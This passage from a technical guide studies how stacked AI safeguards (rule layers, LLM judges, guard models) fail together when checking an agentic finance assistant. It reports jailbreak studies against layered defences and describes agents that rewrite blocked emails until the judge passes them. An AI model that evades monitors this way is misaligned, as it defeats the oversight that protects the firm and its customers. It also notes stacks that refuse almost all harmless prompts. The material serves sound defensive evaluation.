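For the firm, the semicolon case is the most worrying of these. A judge with the same fault could block an invoice over a misspelt street name and pass one with a changed account number. Ordinary code can compare account numbers, but no fixed check can rank every possible problem by seriousness. The firm therefore needs people to label a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including actions it allowed, because reviewing only blocked actions would never reveal the harmful ones it missed.

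## Testing whether layers fail together

At the middle threshold, the firm's classifiers miss 10.5% of violations, or about 51 of the 490 each month. The firm can tolerate only 15. An obvious remedy is to add a second judge. If it also misses 10.5%, about 1.1% of violations (10.5% of 10.5%) should get past both, or about 5 a month.

This multiplication is the usual argument for stacking guardrails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case using all ten is no safer than using one.

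Most pairs of layers fall somewhere in between. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two layers that check the same cases, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that both miss:

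both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula needs no assumptions about how the layers work, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. The multiplication argument leaves out the second term, which is 0.094 × *ρ* for two judges that each miss 10.5%. The firm's limit of 15 in 490 is 3.1%, so a correlation above about 0.21 would exceed it. With a correlation of 0.43, about 25 violations a month get past both judges. The second judge still halves the misses, but the firm expected it to remove nine-tenths of them.

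### Common causes

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables or defeats several layers at once. One possible common cause at the firm is that the supplier's account number on file doesn't always reach the judge. Because of that gap, one judge lets through about 8 of the month's 20 wrong transfers. If the firm added a second, equally accurate judge that read the same incomplete record, nearly 8 would still get past both, because the missing number defeats both judges. Multiplying the two miss rates would wrongly predict about 3. If the number were always supplied, a single judge would let through only 1.

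Engineers who design safety equipment often describe shared causes with a beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In a simple version for two equally reliable layers, a fraction *β* of each layer's misses has a shared cause and the rest are independent:

both miss ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

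If a tenth of each judge's misses have a shared cause, the joint miss rate rises from 1.1% to 1.9%. Even a small shared cause produces a large relative increase when independent failures are rare.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Reply to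 the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* later described the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, and programs with correlated failures can still be useful together.

Two programs, or two judges, can fail together without having copied the same mistake, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s. Suppose 98 of the firm's 490 violations are so unclear that each judge has a 50% chance of missing each one, while each judge misses only 2 or 3 of the other 392. Each judge then misses about 51 in total, the familiar 10.5%. Even if the judges' guesses on the unclear cases are independent, both judges miss about 24 or 25 of the same violations, nearly five times the predicted number.

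In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 predicted. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

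The firm's judges all apply the same written policy, so any two of them are likely to go wrong on the same unclear wording, as the firm's human readers did. Buying one of the judges from another company won't make the wording clearer.

### Yang's test of rules and judges

Yang measured how often layers that check agents' actions miss the same cases. He used 1,119 actions from three collections, of which 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". The misses are all among the 560 actions labelled "block".

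The rule layer had 174 regular expressions, which are patterns that software searches for in text. The four judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each judge read the proposed action and returned "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which passes the decision to a person. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

Here are two of the pairs, with "review" counted as stopping the action:

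| Pair | Misses alone, of 560 | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 |

The rule layer and the judge missed about as many cases together as multiplying their miss rates would predict, but the two judges missed almost five times as many together as their own miss rates would predict. The correlation between the two judges was 0.43, the figure used above for the firm's two judges.

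To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would do as well. For two layers, let *g* = √(*p*₁*p*₂), the geometric mean of their miss rates. If *n* independent layers each missed at rate *g*, all of them would miss with probability *gⁿ*. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the rule layer and Opus, *P* is 7/560, or 0.0125, and *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The result is 4.38/2.13, or 2.06 layers. For Haiku and Opus, *P* is 29/560 and *g* is 0.105. The result is 2.96/2.25, so the firm would pay for two judges and get the equivalent of about 1.32 layers.

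A count above 2 means that the pair missed slightly fewer cases together than expected if their misses were independent, which can happen by chance. If one layer is much more accurate than the other, the lowest possible count is above 1, even when all of the better layer's misses fall among the other's. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside each count. For the rule layer and Opus, it is 1.06.

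The gap between the two kinds of pair didn't depend on one judge:

| Stack | "Review" counts as stopped | "Review" counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The last row is uncertain because all five layers missed together only twice.

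Judges from different vendors didn't reliably do better. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and each pair it formed with another judge counted as only 1.26 to 1.43 layers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly reports that programs written by language models failed together to a consistent degree, regardless of who made the models.

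The rule layer's advantage plausibly comes from matching characters, whereas judges interpret text. A strange phrasing that confuses two language models may still contain the string a rule looks for. But a rule layer only helps with cases its rules cover. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of violations in two of the collections. Its developers had used one of these for tuning and the other to find missing rules. In the third collection, which covered subjects such as cloud credentials and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 violations (52.9%).

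Pairing the firm's judge with a rule layer that missed 52.9% of violations would be slightly worse than using two correlated judges, even if the rule layer's misses were independent of the judge's. About 27 violations a month would get past the judge and the rule layer, compared with 25 past the two correlated judges.

### What a new layer adds

Yang also measured what each layer added to a stack of three judges. There are four ways to leave out one of the four judges, so he tried all four and added up the violations that the new layer caught and the three judges had missed. These totals count "review" as not stopping the action:

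| Layer added | Miss rate alone | New catches over the four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A simpler list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the remaining judge were about equally accurate alone, but adding the rule layer to the stack caught almost four times as many additional violations as adding the judge. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but did not improve the stack. On the unfamiliar collection, all four judges had already caught every violation that the new rules caught. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement, but a customer with three judges would get no additional protection on these cases.

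The cloud rules even made the layer-equivalent count look worse. On the unfamiliar collection, the count for the rule layer and Opus fell from 2.05 to 1.88, although the one case they both missed was the same before and after. The rule layer's own miss rate had dropped, so the formula gave a lower expected number of joint misses. The count helps to choose candidates, but the firm should base its decision on how many violations get through.

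### Counting "review" verdicts

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 violations, far more often than any other layer. If "review" counts as a stop, it missed 8 violations. If not, it missed 55. This one choice changed five of Yang's conclusions:

| Result | "Review" counts as stopped | "Review" counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
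| Significant wins for a rule layer and a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Violations it adds as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Each time, counting "review" as a stop favoured the judge that used it most. GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge in the left-hand column and seems to fail on different cases from the others, but it doesn't stand out in the right-hand column.

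Which column applies depends on the person who receives the escalations, and Yang had no data on such a person. The firm can use a figure between the two. If a reviewer stops a fraction *h* of the violations that a judge escalates, the judge's effective misses are:

misses + (1 − *h*) × escalated violations

A reviewer who stops nine in ten would leave GPT-5.5 with about 13 misses (2.3%), while one who stops half would leave about 32 (5.6%). The firm should measure *h* with its own reviewer and normal workload.

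The reviewer can also share the judge's mistakes. Ghanem points out that independence is a relationship between two checks, and that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. The firm could hide the judge's explanation until the head of finance has recorded a first opinion.

### Independence remains unproved

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but he may have had too few cases to detect one. He therefore ran a test designed to show that any association was small.

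The test uses the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing a case that the rule layer missed with its odds of missing a case that the rule layer caught. The ratio is 1 if the two fail independently. Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2, and none of the four pairs met that standard after he corrected for running several tests. With "review" counted as a stop, three of the pairs had so few joint misses that they would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the interval for the ratio ran from 0.31 to about 10.

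All four pairs passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. But two judges that clearly weren't independent, with an odds ratio of 8.5, also passed. Yang had said in advance that such a result would disqualify the test, and he reports that he did not establish independence. He had taken the 0.30 threshold from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which they have since revised.

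Yang's results also call for caution because he built the software whose rules he tested, and his three collections come from the same project. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, every layer missed most of the cases. He scored each pair of layers from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence. Pairs with a rule layer still did better than pairs of judges, scoring 0.43 to 0.49 compared with 0.11 to 0.19, but they were only about halfway to independence.

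He reran the main test with fixed model versions after finding that one judge had sometimes run on a version he hadn't requested. The individual miss rates changed considerably, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. His general finding is probably safer to rely on than any of his rates.

### Safeguards against an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attackers who adjust their prompts to the safeguards in front of them. They distinguish three quantities that a test of a stack might measure:

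| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using different prompts for each? |
| Shared failure on one prompt | Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same input? |
| Success against the whole stack | How often does an attacker beat all the safeguards running together? |

The correlation formula applies to the middle row. An attacker might need a different prompt to get the same request past each of two safeguards. The top row would then show a shared weakness even though no single prompt gets past both.

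They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. Two safeguards checked for unusual text, and two were simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The fifth was a guard model that screened prompts and responses. The sixth was a system prompt encouraging refusal, which wouldn't count as a layer in the firm's stack. The seventh took a majority vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt.

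Before comparing safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack repeatedly against the unprotected model. The sets of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. This correlation can't be evidence of a shared weakness in safeguards, since no safeguard was present.

Leaving out the guard model, pairs of safeguards had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. These exceed the baseline by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differ by up to 0.094. Without the baseline, the safeguards would seem to share serious weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they can't attribute the shared failures to any particular pairing of safeguards, but they don't conclude that the safeguards are independent.

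In the test on identical prompts, two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so they had a correlation of 1 with each other and with having no safeguard. Four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference to these prompts. A firm that tests pairs of layers should therefore include a run with no layers, or it may mistake two inactive checks for two checks with the same blind spot.

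The guard model provided most of the protection, reducing the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. But a second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore be far too low for another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the whole stack. With all seven safeguards, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, too few for a useful comparison with the rate predicted from the individual results. They also tested the six safeguards other than the guard model. The predicted success rate was 47.3%, but the actual rate was 57.3%. The best of the six let through 64.7% of attacks on its own, so combining them helped less than half as much as predicted.

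False refusals were worse. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. With all seven in place, the model refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

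The exact percentages won't carry over to the firm's assistant, because the experiments used single chat messages and two small, old models. On the other model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the stack refused every harmless prompt, but the attack on six safeguards again succeeded more often than predicted (6.3% vs. 1.3%).

### What the two studies can tell the firm

Yang gave every layer the same actions and combined the recorded verdicts. This suits ordinary errors, such as a miscopied account number. Alotaibi and Ahmed let an attacker respond to the safeguards, which is closer to the forged invoice if its sender keeps trying new versions. An attacker who knows the firm's rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a count of 2 layers in Yang's test may not hold against such an attacker.

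The studies seem to disagree about correlation because they use different baselines. Yang finds that judges fail together, but he compares his pairs with independence, where the correlation is 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed find no pair that stands out, but they compare theirs with repeated attacks, where the correlation is 0.620. Most of their pairs would count as strongly correlated by Yang's standard.

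Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested different kinds of layer from Yang. They had no hand-written rules about actions, and their closest equivalent, a statistic for detecting unusual text, blocked almost nothing on Vicuna. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Yang's result for rules and judges.

Neither study can establish how much of the overlap comes from hard cases and how much from similar layers. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured it. Alotaibi and Ahmed put it at 71% for Vicuna and 34% for Llama-2. The firm can count the violations that get through without knowing the cause, but the cause matters when it chooses a remedy. More information may make a hard case easier, while a weakness common to language models calls for another kind of check.

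### Testing the firm's own stack

Production logs won't provide the data. When one layer blocks an action, the gate usually stops there, so nobody learns what the remaining layers would have decided. The firm needs a separate test:

1. Decide how to count "review" verdicts, and record the model version behind every verdict.
2. Run every layer on the same violations and the same legitimate actions, even if another layer has already blocked them.
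3. Count the violations that each layer misses and those that every layer in a proposed stack misses. Compare the joint count with the prediction for independent layers.
4. Count false blocks in the same way, including those that layers have in common.
5. Assemble the chosen stack and run the whole assistant on the requests that led to those actions.
6. Have a tester attack the assembled stack, changing tactics after each block, and report those results separately.

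Suppose the firm has given its judge the release dates and supplier histories it lacked. On 400 violations and 10,000 legitimate actions, the judge now misses 40 and wrongly blocks 50. The firm is considering two additions. One is another judge. The other is a code check that compares account numbers and searches outgoing messages for unreleased product names and listed identifiers. These are the invented results:

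| Addition to the judge | Its own misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge | 40 | 4 | 20 | 1.30 |
| Code check | 80 | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |

The code check complements the first judge better than the second judge does, even though it misses twice as many violations overall. Of the 40 violations that the first judge misses, the code check catches 31 and the second judge catches 20.

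False blocks need their own count, because overlap has the opposite effect on them. If any layer can block an action, then for two layers:

total false blocks = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − those in common

Suppose the code check wrongly blocks 30 legitimate actions, including 10 that the judge also blocks. The total is 70, or 0.7%, against the firm's limit of 0.8%. The firm can't predict the overlap in false alarms from the overlap in misses. In Yang's study, the rule layer's misses were not significantly correlated with the DeepSeek judge's, but both layers raised false alarms on 6 of the same harmless actions. Each had 17 false alarms among 246 actions, so they would have shared about 1 if their false alarms were independent.

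The firm could reduce false blocks by having the gate block only what both layers flag. A violation would then get through if either layer missed it. With the code check, 40 + 80 − 9, or 111, of the 400 violations would get through, so the firm keeps blocking anything that either layer flags.

It then runs the assembled assistant. One violation that both layers had missed doesn't recur, because an earlier block leads the assistant to abandon the task. In two other cases the assistant rewrites a blocked email, and both layers pass the new version. The gate has now missed 10 violations in 400 and wrongly blocked 76 actions in 10,000. At those rates, it would miss about 12 of the month's 490 violations, within the limit of 15, and wrongly stop about 755 legitimate actions, within the limit of 795.

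Ten misses are too few to be conclusive. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.2%, or 21 violations a month. More test cases would narrow the range, but testing can prove only so much about very rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. If two layers each missed one violation in 1,000, independence would predict one joint miss in a million. The firm would need about 3 million violations without a joint miss to support that figure, or roughly 500 years of its traffic.

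The firm also held the dispatcher's choices fixed throughout this test, so that each request went to the same agent and the same checks every time.

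## Testing dispatch that varies between runs

In production, the dispatcher can choose different checks on each run, so the firm can't tell from one successful test of the plumber request which checks will run next time.

### Why the same request takes different routes

The best-known cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. But Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab pointed out in a September 2025 article, quoted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), that it often varies.

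The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. If two tokens are almost tied, the resulting rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text. Willison (2025) quotes the article's conclusion that changing load, and therefore changing batch size, is the main reason nearly all hosted models vary. The article rejects the common explanation that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. The route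 of the plumber's request may therefore depend on how many requests other customers are sending at the time.

Horace He's team ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). The team then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, and all the outputs matched. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte say the fix was built on vLLM, open-source software for running models. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. A firm that rents its model can't install these kernels itself.

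Variation was still a problem a year later. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) repeatedly ran a router that learns from its mistakes, using the same settings and random seed each time. Its accuracy differed by up to 11.8 percentage points between runs. They explain that small differences build up because one different answer changes what the router learns next.

Dispatch can also vary for reasons that better kernels don't fix. The dispatcher may read the earlier conversation or a newly arrived email along with the request. If the assistant looks up the invoice and the supplier record in parallel, the order in which they arrive may affect its next step. A timeout can trigger a retry, in which the model writes the request from scratch. A new model version can also change how requests are routed.

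Agents also alter the context when they pass work on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 10 of them, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents who answered never received the real question. The count is approximate because a language model traced the failures, following written rules.

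### Repeatable but wrong

Two runs can differ in wording and still do the same thing. Weber and Taneja asked four models 42 database questions three times each. Depending on the model, the three answers were identical, character for character, on only 11 to 26 questions, but every model got the right result all three times on at least 32 (76%). Much of the variation was harmless, so the firm should compare routes, parameters and verdicts between runs rather than the text.

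Dispatch that is consistently wrong is more dangerous than dispatch that varies. Weber and Taneja also built a dispatcher that matched each question to a stored database query and filled in the parameters. Over five repeats of 456 requests, it never changed a route or a parameter, and it always chose the right query. But 51 of the parameters were end dates for queries that exclude the end date itself. The dispatcher got all 51 wrong because it supplied the last day of the month instead of the first day of the next month.

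A deterministic dispatcher can also choose the wrong route. If the firm sends every message containing "invoice" to the payments agent, "tell the plumber his invoice is wrong" will go there every time. Determinism still helps, because one test will reveal this mistake and another will show whether the firm has fixed it. If a dispatcher instead chooses the wrong route once in 50 runs, a single test will probably miss the mistake.

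### Routers that cannot defer

A dispatcher should be able to defer a decision when it can't determine where to send a request. Weber and Taneja tested a router that decided whether a system should look up the answer to a question or respond directly. The router made 30,240 scored decisions and deferred none of them, because they hadn't built the deferral option their design called for. It calculated a confidence score that no other software used. When its reply was unreadable, it took a default route.

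Training the router on its mistakes reduced its error rate from 38.2% to 23.7%, but the share of decisions in which it answered directly when it should have looked something up rose from 0% to 7.1%. This increase is smaller than the 11.8-point spread between identical runs, although it appeared in all six runs.

A dispatcher that can defer can still answer wrongly. Given 80 deliberately awkward questions, the database dispatcher declined about nine in ten of those it had no suitable query for. It accepted 50 questions and got 13 wrong, usually by choosing the right query but misreading a detail.

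The dispatcher's ability to decline questions also depended on its catalogue. When the catalogue had at least 20 queries and one of them resembled the question, the dispatcher accepted 18.8% of the questions it should have declined. Neither condition alone caused such errors.

The firm therefore gives its dispatcher a route for asking the user what they mean, and makes this the default for unreadable replies. Its test cases include "sort out the plumber", which could mean paying him, emailing him or correcting his record. The firm reruns these cases whenever it adds an agent.

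### Checks that depend on the route

The defaults in OpenAI's agent software can turn a change of route into a change of protection. Suppose the plumber request always starts with the triage agent. On one run the payments agent acts next and the email agent writes the final answer. On another the order is reversed. Under the rules in OpenAI's documentation, the firm would get this coverage:

| Check | Where the firm attaches it | Email agent answers last | Payments agent answers last |
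|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak check | Input of the triage agent | Runs | Runs |
| Check for suspicious payment requests | Input of the payments agent | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Check for confidential information | Output of the email agent | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Code check and judge | Payment and email tools | Run | Run |

The second check runs only if a conversation starts with the payments agent, so it is less useful than it looks in a list of safeguards. Whether the third runs depends on the route. Only the checks on the tools protect the tools' actions in either order. Human approval can also be attached to a tool, and OpenAI says it still interrupts the run after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

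Timing can change the outcome even when the route and verdict stay the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, input checks still run in parallel with the model by default. Suppose the jailbreak check takes 0.8 seconds. If the model takes 1.2 seconds to call a tool, the check stops the run first, but if the model takes only 0.5 seconds, the tool may already have acted. A log containing only the check's verdict would show a success in both cases. The firm turns on blocking mode and accepts the extra 0.8 seconds, and its tests record when each action took effect.

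### The interval between check and action

A correct verdict can become wrong before the system acts on it. At 10:00:00 the gate confirms that an £840 payment is going to the plumber's account on file. At 10:00:02 a bookkeeper corrects the account number, and at 10:00:03 the payment tool sends the money to the old account.

Wang and colleagues give a condition for avoiding this. Let *G*₁ be what the first control guarantees, *A*₂ what the next one assumes, and Γ the facts that the designers assume about the surroundings. For deterministic controls, the combination is sound if:

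Γ and *G*₁ together imply *A*₂

Here *G*₁ is "the account matched the file at 10:00:00", and *A*₂ is "the account matches the file when the money leaves". *G*₁ implies *A*₂ only if Γ includes "nobody edits supplier records in between", which is false at this firm. The combination can therefore fail even when each control works as its designer intended.

The parameters can also change after the judge approves the payment, since a formatting step might rewrite them. Wang and colleagues recommend tying the approval to a version where the system supports it, or comparing and updating in one step. The firm's gate could approve the payment's exact parameters against version 17 of the supplier record. The payment tool would reject the payment if either had changed, and would lock the record until the bank accepted the payment.

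Human approval makes the interval longer. In OpenAI's software, a tool call that needs review pauses the run, and the application can store the run's state and resume it later. The head of finance might approve a payment on Thursday using a supplier record that the assistant read on Monday. The gate should therefore check the account and the daily total again after he approves.

### What retries do to the miss rate

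Retries give a harmful action more chances. In the test of layers in the previous section, Yang's rule layer and one judge together missed 1.25% of violations. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each violation. If every attempt has an independent chance *β* of getting through, Ray gives the probability that at least one of *H* attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − *β*)ᴴ

With *β* = 0.0125 and *H* = 5, this is 6.1%. But if the verdict on each violation never changes, the same 1.25% get through however often the agent tries, and the rest never do. Reality can fall between these figures:

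| What happens on repeated attempts | Violations that get through at least once in five |
|---|---|
| Both layers give fresh, independent verdicts | 6.1% |
| The rule layer's verdict stays fixed and the judge's is fresh | 5.2% |
| The stack misses 2.5% of violations half the time and never misses the others | 2.4% |
| Neither verdict ever changes | 1.25% |

The second row applies to an agent that resubmits the same text. The rule layer missed 75 of 560 violations and would miss the same 75 each time. The judge missed 7 of those 75, or 9.3%. At that rate, with five independent verdicts on each violation, about 39% of the 75 would get through at least once, which is 5.2% of all violations.

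Yang found the judges' verdicts stable when he collected them again, presenting cases one at a time, which suggests results near the bottom of the table. An agent that rewrites its proposal after each block may succeed more often than that, since even the rule layer receives new text. An attacker who learns from each block could exceed 6.1%, because the formula assumes a constant miss rate.

Retries may also achieve little. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the system responded to a problem, usually with a new plan or a retry. None of these responses fully removed the underlying error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The study included only failures, though, so it can't show how often retries succeed.

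Repeating a harmless payment can cause harm. If the bank pays the plumber but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant may pay him again. Two payments of £840 total £1,680, which is below the daily cap of £2,000. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

Conventional software prevents duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique key, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. In another cited benchmark, adding such a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. But a language model may word the second request differently, and a key calculated from the wording wouldn't match. The firm's own code should issue one key per invoice and reuse it on every attempt.

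### How blocking changes later proposals

Before turning on a gate, a firm might run the judge over old logs and count what it would have blocked. Ray proves that this count can be misleading. Two assistants might both propose to email the unreleased price list. Without a gate, they produce identical logs and get identical scores from the judge. With a gate, the first assistant stops after the block, while the second sends the prices in a new message that the judge doesn't flag. No method that uses only the old logs and scores can determine which assistant the firm has.

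In Ray's test on 389 matched pairs of episodes, with a 7-billion-parameter judge, attacks succeeded only without the gate on 29 tasks and only with it on 22. The outcome changed on 51 tasks, but the net improvement was 7, too small to distinguish from chance. The firm can't separate the gate's effect from ordinary variation with a single pair of runs, so it should also compare two runs without the gate.

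A gate that tracks earlier blocks can respond to this behaviour. In a small mathematical model of an agent that may retry once, Ray calculated the lowest cost of keeping unsafe episodes to 5%. The cost was 0.551 for a gate that used the full history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. The agent is invented, but the results support counting blocks across a task instead of treating each proposal as new.

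### Testing and fixing the firm's dispatch

The firm now tests the whole assistant with the dispatcher free to choose:

1. Restore the mailbox, ledger and supplier records to the same state before each run.
2. Run each case 20 times, at both busy and quiet hours.
3. Record the route, the checks that ran, their verdicts, the exact parameters, any retries and the time at which each action took effect.
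4. Group the results by case.
5. For cases that vary, hold the route fixed and repeat them, to find out whether the dispatcher or the judge is responsible.

Twenty runs aren't enough to find every route. If the dispatcher takes a route 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs. The firm runs its most serious cases 59 times, which reduces that chance to about 5%.

Wang and colleagues estimate the chance that the system stops a case on all *k* attempts as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. If a case fails once in 20 runs, a random group of 5 of those runs includes the failure a quarter of the time. The estimated chance of stopping all five attempts is therefore only 75%, provided each run starts from the same state.

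Here are the invented results for the 400 violations used to test the layers:

| Result over 20 runs | Cases | Runs in which the violation got through |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped every time | 372 | 0 |
| Got through every time | 7 | 140 |
| Got through sometimes | 21 | 140 |

In total, 280 of 8,000 runs (3.5%) let a violation through. At that rate, about 17 of the month's 490 violations would get through, above the limit of 15. With the route fixed, the estimate was 12. The extra runs repeat the same 400 cases, so they add little evidence about violations that the firm hasn't collected.

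According to the records, 80 of the 140 intermittent failures happened because the dispatcher chose the supplier-records agent, which can also send emails and payments. The integration correctly follows a weak design, which gives that agent the judge but not the code check.

The firm moves the code check into the payment and email tools, so every route must pass it. The same code compares the record version and uses the invoice's key. It also counts blocks across the whole task and sends the case to the head of finance after the second one. In a rerun, 200 of the 8,000 runs let a violation through, which brings the estimate back to 12 a month. Because a check that runs on more routes can block more legitimate requests, the firm also reruns a sample of those. False blocks stay at about 76 in 10,000.

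A fixed check can decide only what its rules can express. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which fixed rules check every action first and a judge handles what they can't settle. Adding hand-written rules for cloud systems raised the rules' accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 48% to 56%, but brought no improvement in three categories, including database queries, where harmful and harmless actions often look alike. The firm's code can compare two account numbers on every route, but the judge still has to assess the email about the customer with the bakery.

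The judge's changing verdicts account for the other 60 intermittent failures. The firm can store each block and reuse it so that an agent can't get a fresh verdict on an unchanged proposal. It should reuse a block only when the text, parameters and relevant records match exactly. When Yang tried reusing verdicts for actions that merely looked similar, accuracy was about 58%.

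## Planning for failed dependencies

The firm ran all its tests with every service working. In production, the identity service will sometimes go down and the judge will sometimes take a minute to reply, so the firm has to decide in advance what happens to a payment when the gate can't finish its checks.

### Four ways for a dependency to fail

Besides its five outside services, the gate needs its policy, a registry of the tools the assistant may call, and a clock, which are easy to leave off the list. Each dependency can fail in four ways:

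| The gate needs | No answer | Late answer | Unreadable answer | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or classifier | The endpoint is down | The verdict arrives after the timeout | The reply contains no verdict | An untested model answers "safe" |
| Policy store | The file is missing | New rules arrive an hour after they take effect | A typo stops the file from loading | Last month's policy loads without an error |
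| Identity service or recipient directory | The connection fails | "Allowed" arrives after the user has revoked access | The reply doesn't name the user | The reply uses permissions from 9:55 |
| Tool registry | The list is empty | A new tool goes live before its entry arrives | An entry has no risk level | The payment tool appears as read-only |
| Ledger or clock | The ledger is offline | A transfer appears only after the next check | An amount has no currency | A clock that runs an hour fast resets the daily cap at 11 p.m. |

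The gate can detect a missing, late or unreadable answer, but it can detect a plausible wrong answer only if the answer includes something to check, such as the time of the observation or the model version.

The firm must choose a timeout and decide how strictly to read replies, and both affect how often the gate fails. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a judge that checks prompts to coding agents for passwords, personal data and confidential business information. Its default timeout is 10 seconds. The median response time was 0.67 seconds, but the slowest 5% of replies took about 2.4 seconds or more, so a 2.4-second timeout would have caused a failure on about one request in 20.

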